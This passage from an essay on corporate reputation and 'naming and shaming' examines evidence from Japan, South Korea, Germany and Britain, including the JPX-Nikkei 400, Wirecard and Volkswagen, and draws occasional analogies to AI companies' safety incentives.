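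The arithmetic is right only if lenders do not react, and they can raise their rates or refuse to renew a loan. A company with large debts is also more exposed to a fall in profits, because it owes the same interest in a bad year. So heavy borrowing explains why shareholders have little influence better than it explains why companies would not fear disgrace in general. In *Sign and Cost of Corporate Scandals*, the final report of a related research project that ran from 2019 to 2024, Omura found no statistically significant link between media reports of fraud and a company's funding cost. Omura concluded that in some industries, and for some kinds of misconduct, "the one who does wrong wins."

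### Rankings and published lists

Scandals show what happens to companies after exposure, but the best evidence that managers change their behaviour to avoid embarrassment comes from a stock index. In 2014 the Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and the media company Nikkei launched the JPX-Nikkei 400, which each year selects 400 large Japanese companies, mainly for their profitability. The press soon nicknamed it "the shame index" because of how excluded companies felt. No law requires a company to be highly profitable, so managers had little reason to fear a fine for ignoring the index.

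Chattopadhyay, Shaffer and Wang (2019), in *Governance through Shame and Aspiration*, used the index's published formula to work out where each company ranked. The formula gives 40% of the weight to a company's rank on return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital), 40% to its rank on operating profit and 20% to its rank on market value. Managers near the cut-off had the strongest reason to try harder, because a small change in performance could move their company into or out of the index. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore compared companies ranked 301 to 500 with companies ranked 501 to 800, before and after the index existed.

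Companies near the cut-off raised their return on equity by 2.4 percentage points more than the others, an increase of about 40% over their earlier average. The same method found no effect in five earlier periods, when there was no index to join. This makes it unlikely that companies with those rankings were improving faster anyway.

Managers might have been motivated by money, since index membership can attract investors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this by looking at companies in the Nikkei 225, Japan's most prominent share index. These companies already had the country's most heavily traded shares, so they had less to gain financially from joining another index, but being left out embarrassed them more and drew more press attention. They improved more than companies outside the Nikkei 225. The researchers also found no significant gains in financing, sales or executive pay from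 joining the other index. They concluded that managers were acting at least partly to protect their status. This is the strongest evidence that concern for reputation changes what Japanese managers do.

The managers reached the target partly by spending less on research and development. Investors seem to have approved, since the companies' valuations rose. But an AI company that wanted to look good in a ranking could similarly improve whatever the ranking counted and cut back on safety work the ranking left out.

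Companies follow a similar pattern with Japan's voluntary corporate governance code, which from 2015 recommended that they appoint at least two outside directors. Orihara's *Reputation as a Shield* (2024) found that companies which followed the code closely kept more of their value during the COVID-19 pandemic, but those that went beyond the recommendation gained nothing extra. Orihara takes this as evidence that companies benefited from the reputation they earned by complying, rather than from better supervision of managers. If so, soft law can persuade companies to comply but give them little reason to do more.

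The Tokyo Stock Exchange has since tried publicity more deliberately. In March 2023 it asked companies on its two main markets, Prime and Standard, to voluntarily analyze their cost of capital and publish plans for improving their performance. From January 15, 2024, it published a monthly list of companies that had done so. In its October 2023 notice, the exchange presented the list as a way to inform investors and encourage the remaining companies. The NZ Herald quoted David Mitchinson, an investor at Zennor Asset Management, who called it a "name-and-shame strategy" and noted that only 31% of companies had responded so far.

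The list names only companies that complied, but Yamashita (2025), in *Tokyo Stock Exchange Initiative on Cost of Capital and Stock Price*, reports that investors and securities firms used it to work out which companies had not. By March 2025, over 90% of Prime companies had responded. Yamashita, who heads policy engagement at the exchange's New York office, attributes this to peer pressure. He adds that when the exchange published examples of poor disclosures without naming the companies, a "cultural aversion to embarrassment" led many others to improve theirs.

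Culture can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the companies on the Standard Market still had not responded. Companies on both markets are Japanese, but the Prime Market is for companies that deal with global investors, so its members have a larger and more demanding audience. Publishing a plan also takes little effort, and Yamashita acknowledges that investors find many of the plans perfunctory.

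D'Ercole, Yamada and Wagner (2025), in *Investor Repricing of Chronic Undervaluation*, studied how share prices responded. The exchange was especially concerned about companies whose shares were worth less than the net assets in their accounts. The price effect grew smoothly the more undervalued a company was, without the jump at that threshold that should have appeared if embarrassment were driving prices. They found little evidence of a lasting "price-of-shame" or of strong effects spreading within industries, where Yamashita had seen the peer pressure.

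The list moved share prices sharply, although everything in it was already public in the companies' governance reports. Investors most likely had not collected the information until the exchange put it in one place. An earlier version of the paper, *Sticks, Carrots, and Investor Behavior*, interpreted the reaction as proof that reputation matters to investors. The current version puts more weight on investors noticing cheap shares, and it found no short-run improvement in profits. Yamashita reports that average return on equity on the Prime Market rose from 8.4% to 9.0% in the three years after July 2022, but that figure has no comparison group. The list got companies to publish plans and investors to read them, but there is little sign so far that it made the companies better run.

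### Osaka's pachinko parlours

The exchange wanted the same thing as the companies' investors, but in 2020 Japanese officials tried publicity on pachinko parlours, whose customers wanted them to stay open. Pachinko is a gambling game that resembles pinball. When the government declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 on April 7, prefectures asked the parlours to close but had no legal power to force them. Hundreds closed anyway. In Osaka, about 30 were still open on April 24, when the governor began to name them publicly, according to Gulf News.

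The Japan Times (2020) reported that three of the first six pachinko parlours Osaka named for staying open had closed by Monday, and that Osaka had named three more. Neighbouring Hyogo prefecture named six. An Osaka spokesman said that many parlours had closed since the first announcement. However, Free Malaysia Today's *Osaka to name and shame pachinko parlours flouting lockdown* (2020) concluded that parlours staying open showed how weak a request is compared with an order.

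Half of the first six parlours to be named closed within three days. That is a real response, but there is no good comparison, because unnamed parlours may have been closing at the same rate. In Tokyo, officials pressed 156 open establishments to shut, and by the following Tuesday the governor said that every parlour in the city had closed.

Izanau's *Gambling, Pachinko and the Impact of the COVID-19*, an article on a jobs website, says that naming the Osaka parlours backfired by attracting people to them. This is plausible, because gamblers could use the list to find open parlours. However, before any prefecture had published a name, the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said he had heard that people were crossing prefectural borders to reach open parlours, according to the South China Morning Post. Crowds at the named parlours are therefore weak evidence that naming drew them.

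The more basic difficulty is that gamblers had no complaint against a pachinko parlour for staying open, and the people they might infect were third parties. Pressure therefore had to come from neighbours, landlords, lenders or the owners' own shame, and the industry was already used to disapproval because it skirts the gambling laws by letting winners exchange prizes for cash off the premises. A company whose AI model is popular because it refuses fewer requests would be in a similar position if a regulator published a list of the least restrictive models.

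In February 2021, Japan's parliament let prefectures order businesses to close during an emergency and fine those that refused up to 300,000 yen, then less than $3,000. That is a small amount for a large gambling hall. Publicly naming businesses had evidently persuaded some owners to close, but legislators did not think it was enough for the rest.

### What companies hide

Several Japanese companies have hidden misconduct for decades, so customers had no reason to punish them for it. Kobe Steel, which supplies metal to makers of cars, trains and aircraft, admitted in 2017 that staff had falsified data on the strength of its products, and its investigation traced some of the practice back to the 1970s. In December 2023 an independent committee reported that the carmaker Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, had cheated on safety tests, in one case as early as 1989. A whistleblower had prompted the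 inquiry.

Heavier disgrace would not necessarily have brought these cases out sooner. If confessing to a hidden problem costs a company 40% of what it would lose if someone else exposed it, confessing makes sense only when the chance of exposure is above 40%, whether exposure would cost $1 billion or $10 billion. Fear of disgrace does give the company a stronger reason to prevent the problem. Once the problem exists, though, the decision to confess depends on how likely the company is to be found out and how much better people treat it for coming forward.

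Managers' own interests make this worse. If the chance of exposure is 5% a year, a company that expects to be in business for 20 years faces a 64% chance of being caught and should confess. A president who will retire in five years faces a 23% chance before then and is better off leaving the matter to his successor. Something like this happened at Olympus, where successive presidents kept the company's losses secret. Gen Goto, a law professor writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute, rejects the common claim that Japanese wrongdoers act for the sake of the company. He considers that claim a rationalization, because the presidents would have risked their jobs by disclosing the losses.

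Goto also blames the traditional structure of Japanese companies. Boards consist mostly of insiders, staff expect to stay for life, and people who leave mid-career struggle to find comparable work. Employees who discover misconduct may feel they have to go along with it. The dependence on the group that makes ostracism powerful in Haley's account thus also discourages people from reporting their colleagues. Goto recommends effective internal controls, protection for whistleblowers and genuinely independent directors, all of which make misconduct more likely to be discovered.

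When a scandal does become public, the response can be fast. Fuji Television, one of Japan's main commercial broadcasters, concealed a sexual assault that some of its managers had known about since 2023. Weekly magazines, the part of the press that West had singled out, reported on the affair in December 2024, and the company held a widely criticized press conference in January 2025. Without any order from a court or regulator, dozens of advertisers, including Toyota, withdrew their commercials within days of the press conference, and the chairman and president resigned before the end of the month.

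Advertisers could leave Fuji Television easily, because rival channels reach the same viewers and a company's commercials publicly associate it with the broadcaster. A carmaker that has designed its parts around one supplier's aluminium cannot switch within a week. Even so, Fuji Television's managers concealed the problem for more than a year without consequences. The advertisers' reaction shows how severe a reputational sanction can be in Japan without legal enforcement, but the prospect of it did not make the managers deal with the problem openly.

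Since the Olympus scandal, Japanese companies have usually appointed a "third-party committee" of outsiders to investigate, and critics attacked Fuji Television for being slow to appoint one. These committees publish much of what an American court case would force a company to disclose, so the fear of seeming to hide something has produced a private substitute for one part of the legal system. But the company under suspicion chooses the investigators, and Goto notes complaints that some committees endorse management's version of events or find a scapegoat. Other lawyers object that the reports do not specify their evidence and that the people they accuse have no chance to reply.

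Shareholders can press for more. Dalton Investments, a hedge fund with a long-standing stake in Fuji Television's parent company, called for a third-party committee early in the scandal and later tried to replace directors with its own candidates. Dalton lost the shareholder vote, and the parent company eventually bought back most of Dalton's shares.

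## Whether shame reaches South Korean companies with controlling families and few rivals

Fuji Television's chairman and president lost their jobs within weeks, and its parent company's shareholders could at least vote on who should replace them. Outside shareholders have much less say in many large South Korean companies, because a founding family controls them through a business group known as a chaebol, such as Samsung, Hyundai or SK. Some of these companies also have few domestic competitors, so angry customers have few alternatives. If Haley is right that a good reputation matters more where courts are weak, it should still matter in South Korea, where courts have been lenient towards chaebol families.

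### How a family outlasts public anger

A chaebol family usually keeps control through shares that the group's companies hold in one another. Suppose a family owns 30% of company A, A owns 30% of B, and B owns 30% of C. If small investors hold the rest, 30% is normally enough to choose the board, so the family controls all three companies, but its financial stake in C is only 2.7%. If a scandal cuts C's value by 1 trillion won (about $700 million), the family loses 27 billion won and the other investors lose the rest.

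This changes who bears a reputational sanction. Suppose the family moves 100 billion won out of C into a business it owns outright. Even if exposure is certain and costs C a trillion won, the family ends up about 70 billion won ahead, unless a court makes it return the money. Jinyoung Shin, head of the Korea Corporate Governance Service, complains that journalists and some academics call such families "owners" and treat their authority as natural, although the shareholders own the company.

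Members of controlling families have also returned to their posts after criminal convictions. *What Constitutes "Too Big to Jail?"* (Choi, Kang and Lee, 2018) describes how Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, resigned in April 2008 over charges of tax evasion and breach of duty. A court gave him a suspended sentence, the president pardoned him in December 2009, and he was chairman again by March 2010. His resignation looked like corporate shame, but it lasted less than two years. Hyundai's chairman, Chung Mong-koo, was sentenced to three years in prison for embezzlement and self-dealing. An appeal court suspended the sentence and asked for a $1 billion donation to charity instead, and he too received a pardon.

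Choi, Kang and Lee studied the sentences of 252 convicted corporate offenders and found that defendants connected to a chaebol were 9.9% less likely to go to prison than other white-collar offenders. Those who did go served 19 months less. The leniency was greater for the ten largest groups. Judges often accepted the defence that an illegal transfer had helped the group as a whole rather than the defendant.

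Sangin Park, an economist at Seoul National University, offers another explanation in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Judges who miss promotion often join chaebol legal teams, or law firms that depend on chaebol clients, so judges have a reason not to offend the chaebol. Park expected another suspended sentence for Lee Kun-hee's son, Lee Jae-yong, who had bribed a president. The court instead jailed him in January 2021, but the government paroled him that August and pardoned him a year later. He now chairs Samsung Electronics.

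### Share prices after crimes and harassment

Investors in South Korea react to corporate crime. *Stock Market Reaction to Corporate Crime* (Song and Han, 2017) found that share prices fell around the announcement of a crime, and fell about as much whether the offender was an individual or the company. Among crimes by individuals, white-collar crimes led to larger falls than street crimes. Among crimes by organizations, financial offences led to larger falls than operational ones, and financial companies lost more than other companies. This fits the American evidence that investors punish financial dishonesty especially hard.

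Companies that belonged to a chaebol lost less than those that didn't. The contrast is sharper in *Too Big to Jail?* (2016), an earlier study of 84 indictments and 78 convictions for embezzlement or breach of duty at listed companies between 2004 and 2008. Companies outside the large groups lost a quarter of their market value on average when an accusation was first reported, and three-quarters of their convicted managers eventually lost their positions. The study found neither effect in the large groups.

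One possible reason share prices did not fall is that investors expected the courts to be lenient. According to Park, none of the 28 large-group managers in that study received a prison sentence without probation, while 19 of the 50 others did. If so, the lack of a fall is evidence about the law more than about reputation, because investors saw no reason to expect that the company would lose its leader or face a long legal fight.

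Investors may also have expected the rest of the group to support a troubled affiliate. Such support would protect the affiliate's shareholders at the expense of its sister companies' shareholders.

A third explanation is company size. An embezzlement of 50 billion won is a quarter of the value of a company worth 200 billion won, but about 0.01% of one worth 400 trillion won. A very large company could therefore lose more won and still show a smaller percentage fall. Song and Han also found that companies with more board committees seemed to lose less, but only when the calculation left out company size. This is a reason for caution about the chaebol result too, although their other tests supported it.

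Lee and Choi (2016), in *Estimating the Value of Absolute Power*, partially test the first explanation by examining how share prices across a group responded to court decisions about its controlling shareholder. Detention generally had no significant effect across the group, although it should have lowered prices if an expectation of leniency had been holding them up. When the controlling shareholder went into custody, 46% of the companies gained and 54% lost. Affiliates in which the family held a large stake tended to gain, and those that investors expected to grow quickly tended to lose. Some investors apparently thought a company would do better without the person in charge, which is hard to describe as a reputational loss. Prices may also have adjusted earlier, when the investigation became public.

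Harassment shows the effect of disgrace more clearly than embezzlement does, because it takes nothing from shareholders. Koreans call the abuse of people in a weaker position *gapjil*. The best-known case came in December 2014, when a Korean Air vice president, Heather Cho, ordered a plane back to the gate because she disliked how a flight attendant had served her nuts. *Impact of Emotional Harassment on Firm's Value* (Choi, Park and Choi, 2018) examined 31 news reports of gapjil at listed companies between 2013 and 2018. Over the three days around each report, share prices fell an average of 1.2% more than overall market movements would predict. The fall was about 2.4% in the 12 cases that involved verbal or physical abuse. Both results are statistically weak and far smaller than the 25% one-day fall that Karpoff and colleagues found for accounting fraud.

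Choi, Park and Choi expected conglomerates to suffer more because the press watches them more closely, but the 12 conglomerate cases showed no significant loss, while the other 19 did. They suggest this is because most conglomerates don't sell directly to consumers, whereas smaller companies often do and have many substitutes. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that conglomerates lose less from disgrace.

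### Two data breaches

Two recent data breaches show more directly how customers respond. In April 2025 SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, disclosed that hackers had stolen SIM card data, including authentication keys, belonging to about 23 million subscribers. Roughly 800,000 subscribers had moved to other carriers by mid-July. That is about 3.5% of the total, and some would have left anyway, since about 0.8% cancel in a normal month.

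Many SK Telecom subscribers had contracts with early termination fees. In July 2025 the science ministry concluded that the company was at fault and that customers should be able to leave without paying. SK Telecom then waived the fees for those who left by July 14. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can punish a company by leaving, but these subscribers could do so without a fee only after the government's finding.

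A year later, the company had largely recovered. Newsway (2026), a Korean business news site, reported that the monthly cancellation rate was back to its earlier level of 0.8% and that the company came first in all three main customer satisfaction surveys. Customers were no longer leaving in unusual numbers, but those who had left may not have come back. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported praise for SK Telecom's willingness to accept losses by suspending new sign-ups, but the science ministry had told it to suspend them, so the company was not acting only to protect its reputation.

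The customers who left had only two other network operators to choose from, KT and LG Uplus, apart from small resellers that use the same three networks. Neither was clearly safer. KT's breach became public in September 2025, after most of these customers had moved. Hackers had used it to make unauthorized payments worth about 240 million won from the accounts of 368 people. In July 2026, the privacy regulator fined KT 54 billion won and said it would report the company to the police for deleting logs and submitting false data about a separate malware infection. The regulator's officials told iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site, that police were also looking into the disposal of servers at LG Uplus. They said the regulator's investigations rely on companies' cooperation and often can't obtain enough evidence. Customers choosing between the three operators had even less information than the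 regulator.

Coupang, South Korea's dominant online retailer, disclosed a data breach in November 2025 that affected 33.2 million members and that the company had failed to notice for five months. Daily users reached a record 17.99 million on December 1, probably because people were checking their accounts, then fell below 15 million by late December. Customers could leave without paying a fee, but they would lose Coupang's fast delivery, and *No mass exit* (No, 2025) reported limited movement to rivals. In January the company offered victims vouchers worth up to 50,000 won, about $35. By mid-March, weekly users were only 2.8% below their level just after the disclosure (Financial News, 2026).

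By the third quarter of 2026, Coupang had 25.2 million active customers, half a million more than a year earlier, and they were spending more on average. Its founder and chairman, Bom Kim, said paid membership was at a record high and only a small group had not returned. Kim controls most of the votes through a special class of shares. The head of the Korean subsidiary resigned in December 2025, but Kim remained chairman.

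The disgrace did cost Coupang money. The company lost 354.5 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, after three profitable years and before it had booked either a fine or the cost of a warehouse fire in July. In the third quarter, its main shopping business earned $385 million before interest, tax and similar charges, compared with $705 million a year earlier. Coupang blamed marketing to win customers back, warehouses built for more orders than it was getting, and supply problems. If the breach had caused the whole $320 million fall, the reputational loss in that one quarter would have equalled more than three-quarters of the eventual fine. The true share is smaller, but a company can evidently lose a lot of money keeping its customers even when few of them leave for good.

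In June 2026, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won (about $409 million). TechRepublic (2026) reports that 423.6 billion won of this was for the breach. The rest was for collecting people's browsing records without consent. SK Telecom's earlier fine was 134.8 billion won. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, caps fines at 30 million won. Coupang's shares rose 14% on the day of the privacy fine because investors had expected a larger one, so their earlier price must have reflected fear of the fine as well as any lost reputation.

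*Market Reaction to Security Breach Announcements*, an older event study of Korean companies, found that investors reacted slowly to breaches, and that companies in regulated industries lost significant value after privacy laws took effect in 2007. Legal duties may have made breaches look more serious to customers, as Shapira would expect, or investors may have begun to anticipate penalties.

Lee Eun-hee, a professor emeritus of consumer studies at Inha University, told iNews24 that a heavy fine stigmatizes a retailer immediately, and that the damage lasts even if a court later cancels the fine. Coupang doesn't fit this claim well so far, since it gained half a million active customers in the quarter after its fine.

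The fine did address one group that market pressure had missed. The regulator found that hackers had also taken the details of at least 4.3 million non-members, who had no accounts to close and whose names and addresses Coupang held because customers had sent them parcels. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the regulator formally urged the company four times to notify them. Coupang did not, even though it was under intense public criticism and its founder faced a summons from parliament. The regulator eventually ordered it to publish the sanction, using the law to create publicity.

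### The Namyang boycott

Consumers had much more success against Namyang Dairy, one of the country's largest milk producers. In May 2013, a recording of a salesman abusing a local distributor became public, along with accusations that the company had long forced distributors to buy more products than they wanted. Shoppers began a boycott that lasted for years. They could easily switch to another brand of milk, and the controlling family owned just over half of the company, so it bore more than half of any fall in the value of the shares. Both conditions made Namyang much more vulnerable to a reputational sanction than a typical chaebol.

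Legal penalties were light in these years. The competition authority fined Namyang 12.4 billion won, but the courts cut this to 500 million in 2015, so the boycott is close to a test of reputational pressure alone. Namyang's sales in 2020 were about 30% lower than in 2012, although school closures during the pandemic also reduced demand for milk. Yet the chairman, Hong Won-sik, stayed in charge, and the pressure did not make the company careful. In April 2021 it claimed that one of its yogurt drinks suppressed the virus that causes COVID-19, citing research that had not tested the drink on people.

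The food safety ministry filed a criminal complaint within days, and police searched the company's offices. Hong resigned in tears on May 4, 2021, promised not to pass the company to his children, and agreed to sell the family's shares to Hahn & Company, a private equity firm. Lost sales during the eight-year boycott probably made the family more willing to sell, but the timing suggests that the criminal investigation mattered too.

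Hong then tried to back out of the sale. The buyer sued, and the family kept control until January 2024, when the Supreme Court ordered it to hand over the shares. Prosecutors charged Hong with embezzlement and breach of trust later that year.

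## Whether public naming without a penalty worked in Germany

In the Namyang case, shoppers and the police put pressure on the same family, so it is hard to say which made the chairman resign. German accounting rules come closer to a test of shame alone. From 2005 to 2021, the main sanction for a company with a significant error in its accounts was having to publish the error.

### How the panel and the regulator divided the work

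Until 2004, Germany relied largely on each company's supervisory board and auditors to enforce accounting standards. After scandals such as Enron's in the United States, the government added outside examiners. *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?* (Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Parliament, describes how the two tiers of the new system worked.

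The lower tier was the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body appointed by the government, which began examining accounts in July 2005. It picked some companies at random and examined others because there were concrete signs of an error or because BaFin, the federal financial regulator, asked it to. The panel could not compel anyone to help, so it depended on what managers told it voluntarily. Its budget in 2019 was only about €6 million.

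If the panel found an error and the company accepted the finding, BaFin ordered the company to publish the error. If the company refused to cooperate or disputed the finding, BaFin could open its own examination with official powers. It could also take over if it had serious doubts about the panel's work. Otherwise BaFin had to wait for the panel to finish.

Prosecutors could still charge managers who had falsified accounts, and shareholders could sue. But most accounting errors are not crimes, and a company that had made an honest or careless mistake had little to fear except the publicity.

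### How investors and companies responded

In about the first four years, the panel and BaFin prompted 109 error announcements, mostly by small companies. The SEC, which oversees far more companies, issued 188 comparable releases in the seven years to April 1989. *The market effects of the German two-tier enforcement of financial reporting* (Hecker and Wild, 2012) found that share prices fell significantly after the German announcements, though companies could soften the fall by releasing good news at the same time. There is weak evidence that prices fell further when a lawsuit seemed likely, so part of the fall probably reflected expected legal costs.

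These price falls do not show that other companies took more care. The closest test of deterrence is *Economic Consequences of Accounting Enforcement Reforms* (Ernstberger, Stich and Vogler, 2012), which compared changes at companies under the new system with changes at companies outside it. It found some evidence that companies under the new system did less earnings management, meaning the use of accounting choices to make profits look better. The comparison covers the reforms as a whole, so it can't separate fear of publicity from fear of being examined.

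*From Fair Value to NFTs* (Lattermann, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, includes a co-authored study of German companies that chose to leave the stock exchange, or move to a less regulated part of it, between 2004 and 2021. The panel did not examine companies on the unregulated market, so a company could avoid being named by moving there. A single published error had no clear effect on these decisions. Several errors close together made a company more likely to leave, which the researchers attribute to the cost of repeated examinations. They did not observe that cost directly, but their results give little sign that embarrassment alone drove companies away.

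Publicity had even less effect where nobody checked what companies declared. Germany's corporate governance code asks companies to declare whether they follow its recommendations. Mahr, Nowak and Rott found that these declarations did not move share prices, and that companies that complied more closely did not later perform better on the stock market. They concluded that such codes are ineffective without monitoring and legal enforcement. An AI company's voluntary safety policy that no outsider examines is more like the code than the accounting panel.

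### How Wirecard stayed in business until 2020

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined Germany's main share index, the DAX, in 2018, after a decade of accusations. A shareholders' association questioned its accounts in 2008, the Financial Times began reporting inconsistencies in 2015, and anonymous investors accused it of fraud and money laundering in 2016. The panel's random checks of the accounts for 2011 and 2014 found no errors. Neither the panel nor BaFin appears to have treated the press reports of 2016 and 2017 as concrete evidence that justified an examination.

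In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's Singapore office had used forged contracts to inflate its revenue. On February 15, BaFin asked the panel to examine the company's most recent half-year accounts. The panel, whose normal duties did not include looking for fraud, assigned one auditor to the job.

Three days later, BaFin banned investors for two months from increasing their bets against Wirecard's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and ten short sellers (investors who profit when a share falls) on suspicion of market manipulation. BaFin had some reason for suspicion, because a court had convicted two earlier Wirecard critics of manipulation in 2012. BaFin also fined Wirecard €1.52 million for publishing a half-year report late.

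The newspaper published internal documents in October 2019, and Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to refute the accusations. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify about €1 billion that Wirecard said it held in trust accounts. In June the company's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency on June 25. The panel did not tell BaFin until July 20 that Wirecard had refused to cooperate or disputed its findings. That let BaFin start its own examinations, seventeen months after its request. Nobody had made Wirecard publish an error while it was solvent.

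Parliament reformed the system in 2021. Since January 1, 2022, BaFin alone has examined the accounts of listed companies, and most of the panel's staff have moved there. According to its *Financial reporting enforcement* (2023), BaFin can summon managers, demand information from anyone when there are concrete signs of a breach, and order searches and seizures when the suspected breach is significant. It can also announce that it has opened an examination. BaFin still publishes the errors it finds, and Lattermann notes that naming and shaming remains the main sanction for them.

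### Whether shaming failed or only detection

Legislators seem to have blamed poor detection, since the reform replaced the examiner and kept the sanction. The Wirecard case supports this view. The panel never found anything to publish about the company, but when investors learned that the money was missing, it collapsed within days. For years, exposure had been too unlikely for the threat of such a collapse to deter anyone.

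Wirecard had plenty of bad publicity before 2020, but it did little good. Moody's rated the company investment grade throughout 2019, far more analysts recommended buying the shares than selling them, and two groups of banks lent it large sums in 2018 and 2019. Wirecard responded to its critics with lawsuits and private detectives. Its backers could not tell whether the journalists or the company were lying, and BaFin's actions seemed to support the company. This fits Shapira's argument that reputation depends on official findings. It also shows that officials can weaken a reputational sanction. Langenbucher and colleagues conclude that short sellers were the only market participants who had clearly put public pressure on Wirecard, and BaFin restrained them.

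Shame was also a weak deterrent, because the threat of a damaged reputation works only on a company with an honest business to protect. The Financial Times reported in April 2019 that three partner companies supplied almost all of Wirecard's profit, and KPMG could not confirm that the sales from such partners had taken place. Confessing would probably have destroyed the company, so its managers were better off holding out as long as they could. Better detection would have stopped them earlier, but only the prospect of prison could have deterred them from starting.

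BaFin's lack of power was only part of the problem. Lawyers disagree about whether it could have taken the case from the panel in 2019 by declaring serious doubts, and Langenbucher and colleagues note that banking and market abuse laws gave it other tools. The European Securities and Markets Authority's review found weaknesses both in the panel's procedures and in BaFin's independence from companies and the government, according to EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020). Lattermann and his co-authors think that, in passing the new law, legislators put most of the blame on the panel before the courts had finished with the case, and discarded the strengths of the old system.

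Publicity seems to have worked moderately well on solvent companies that had made ordinary errors, but failed against a fraud the panel was not equipped to find.

### What misconduct costs German companies

Collien, Friedrich and Quick (2023) looked beyond accounting errors in *Characteristics of Firm Misconduct and Effects on Capital Market Reactions*, collecting press reports of 96 cases of illegal misconduct at listed German companies between 2010 and 2019. The average abnormal return over the three days around the news was −3.20%, or −1.94% without six cases of accounting fraud.

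| Type of misconduct | Cases | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud | 6 | −22.19% |
| Money laundering | 5 | −6.32% |
| Deception, such as false product information | 10 | −3.49% |
| Tax evasion | 5 | −1.18% |
| Cartels and other competition offences | 27 | −1.15% |
| Corruption | 15 | −1.05% |
| Insider dealing and other capital market offences | 11 | +0.66% |

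The remaining 17 cases involved several offences at once or did not fit a category. Some of these averages rest on very few companies. The median fall for money laundering was only 1.80%, so one or two large falls must account for much of the 6.32% average. The figure for accounting fraud is close to what Karpoff and colleagues found in the United States.

Collien and colleagues then tested which features of a case made the fall larger. Prices fell 2 to 5 percentage points less when an employee had acted for personal gain than when the crime was meant to benefit the company. This was their most reliable result. One explanation is that a company loses income when it has to stop a profitable crime, but may gain when an employee stops stealing from it.

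Share prices also fell 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more when the misconduct harmed customers, investors or others who dealt with the company than when it harmed strangers, although the difference was consistently significant only when accounting frauds were excluded. Given the mix of cases, that gap implies an average fall of very roughly 0.4% to 1% after harm to strangers. For a company worth €10 billion, typical of the sample, that is a loss of €40 million to €100 million in market value, including any fines that investors expected.

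Confirmed misconduct led to larger falls than suspicion, though this result weakened when accounting frauds were excluded. The size of the fall did not reliably depend on whether the company disclosed the problem itself, which gives managers little reason to confess. Outsiders had revealed 85% of the cases.

Even these modest figures may be too high. *Financial crime and punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2024) combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crimes by listed companies and concluded that the published losses seem exaggerated more than threefold. If the German average of 3.20% were exaggerated as much, the actual loss would be about 1%.

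### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen appears to be a large exception to the rule that investors react little when the victims are strangers. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in about half a million cars to cheat emissions tests. The software was later found in 11 million cars worldwide. *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) cites a report that Volkswagen's shares had fallen 50% within a week. That figure is probably too high, but the shares did fall about 35% in the first two trading days, erasing roughly €25 billion in market value.

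Most of the people who breathed the extra pollution had no business relationship with Volkswagen. But the company had also deceived its customers, who thought they had bought clean cars, so some of the fall may reflect harm to people who could stop buying from it.

Expected legal costs explain much more of the fall. US law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for half a million cars, and Volkswagen also faced recalls and lawsuits. By March 2020 the company put the scandal's total cost in fines and settlements at €31.3 billion. Subtracting that from the €25 billion, as Karpoff and colleagues subtracted fines and settlements, leaves nothing to attribute to lost reputation. The calculation is crude, because investors in 2015 could not have known the eventual bill, much of it fell due years later, and the shares fell further in the following two weeks. Still, it does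 not suggest a large reputational sanction. The group sold more cars in 2016 than in 2015 and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker.

The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that other German carmakers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, also lost sales in the United States after the Volkswagen scandal. They attributed this mainly to damage to the reputation that German carmakers share. Volkswagen's managers had no financial reason to consider other carmakers' losses when they decided to cheat.

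Carberry and colleagues contrast Volkswagen with General Motors, whose faulty ignition switches were linked to 124 deaths. General Motors had known about the part for more than a decade, but its shares fell only 1.8% in the week after the US government took legal action in April 2014. To explain such differences, they studied 345 cases of misconduct in five European countries from 1995 to 2005. Investors reacted more strongly when the first press reports gave clear and credible information that the misconduct had happened, that the company was responsible, and that it came from deeper problems in the organization. Their sample ends before either car scandal, but the explanation fits. A regulator had accused Volkswagen of designing software to deceive it, which is hard to blame on an accident or a single careless engineer.

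Timing and the law probably mattered at least as much. General Motors had been recalling cars since February 2014, so by April investors already knew about the defect. The US road safety regulator could then fine a carmaker at most $35 million, about a five-hundredth of what Volkswagen might have owed for its emissions. General Motors also argued that its 2009 bankruptcy protected it from many older claims. The deaths were a worse harm than the pollution from any comparable number of cars, but investors had much less reason to expect General Motors would have to pay for them.

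## Whether reputation protects strangers as well as customers in the United States and Britain

Volkswagen's investors had to guess at the legal bill. A better test of reputation therefore needs cases in which investors learn of the misconduct and the legal penalty at the same time, and in which some companies harmed customers and others harmed strangers. The distinction between customers and strangers matters for AI safety because the gravest harms people fear from AI, such as an attack on a country's hospitals or power supply, would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with the company that built the model.

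### Forty British enforcement cases

British financial regulation provided such cases between January 2001 and January 2011. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) then supervised banks, insurers and listed companies, while the London Stock Exchange policed its own junior market. Both kept their investigations private until they had established misconduct and settled the penalty. As Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) explain in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, investors therefore learned the facts, the fine and any compensation from a single announcement, whereas a typical American case would take three or four. Shareholder lawsuits are very rare in Britain, so investors did not also have to estimate the costs of later litigation.

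Unlike with the American accounting frauds, there was also no share-price readjustment to subtract. Some companies in the sample had told investors important news too late, but share prices already reflected that news months before the regulator announced the penalty.

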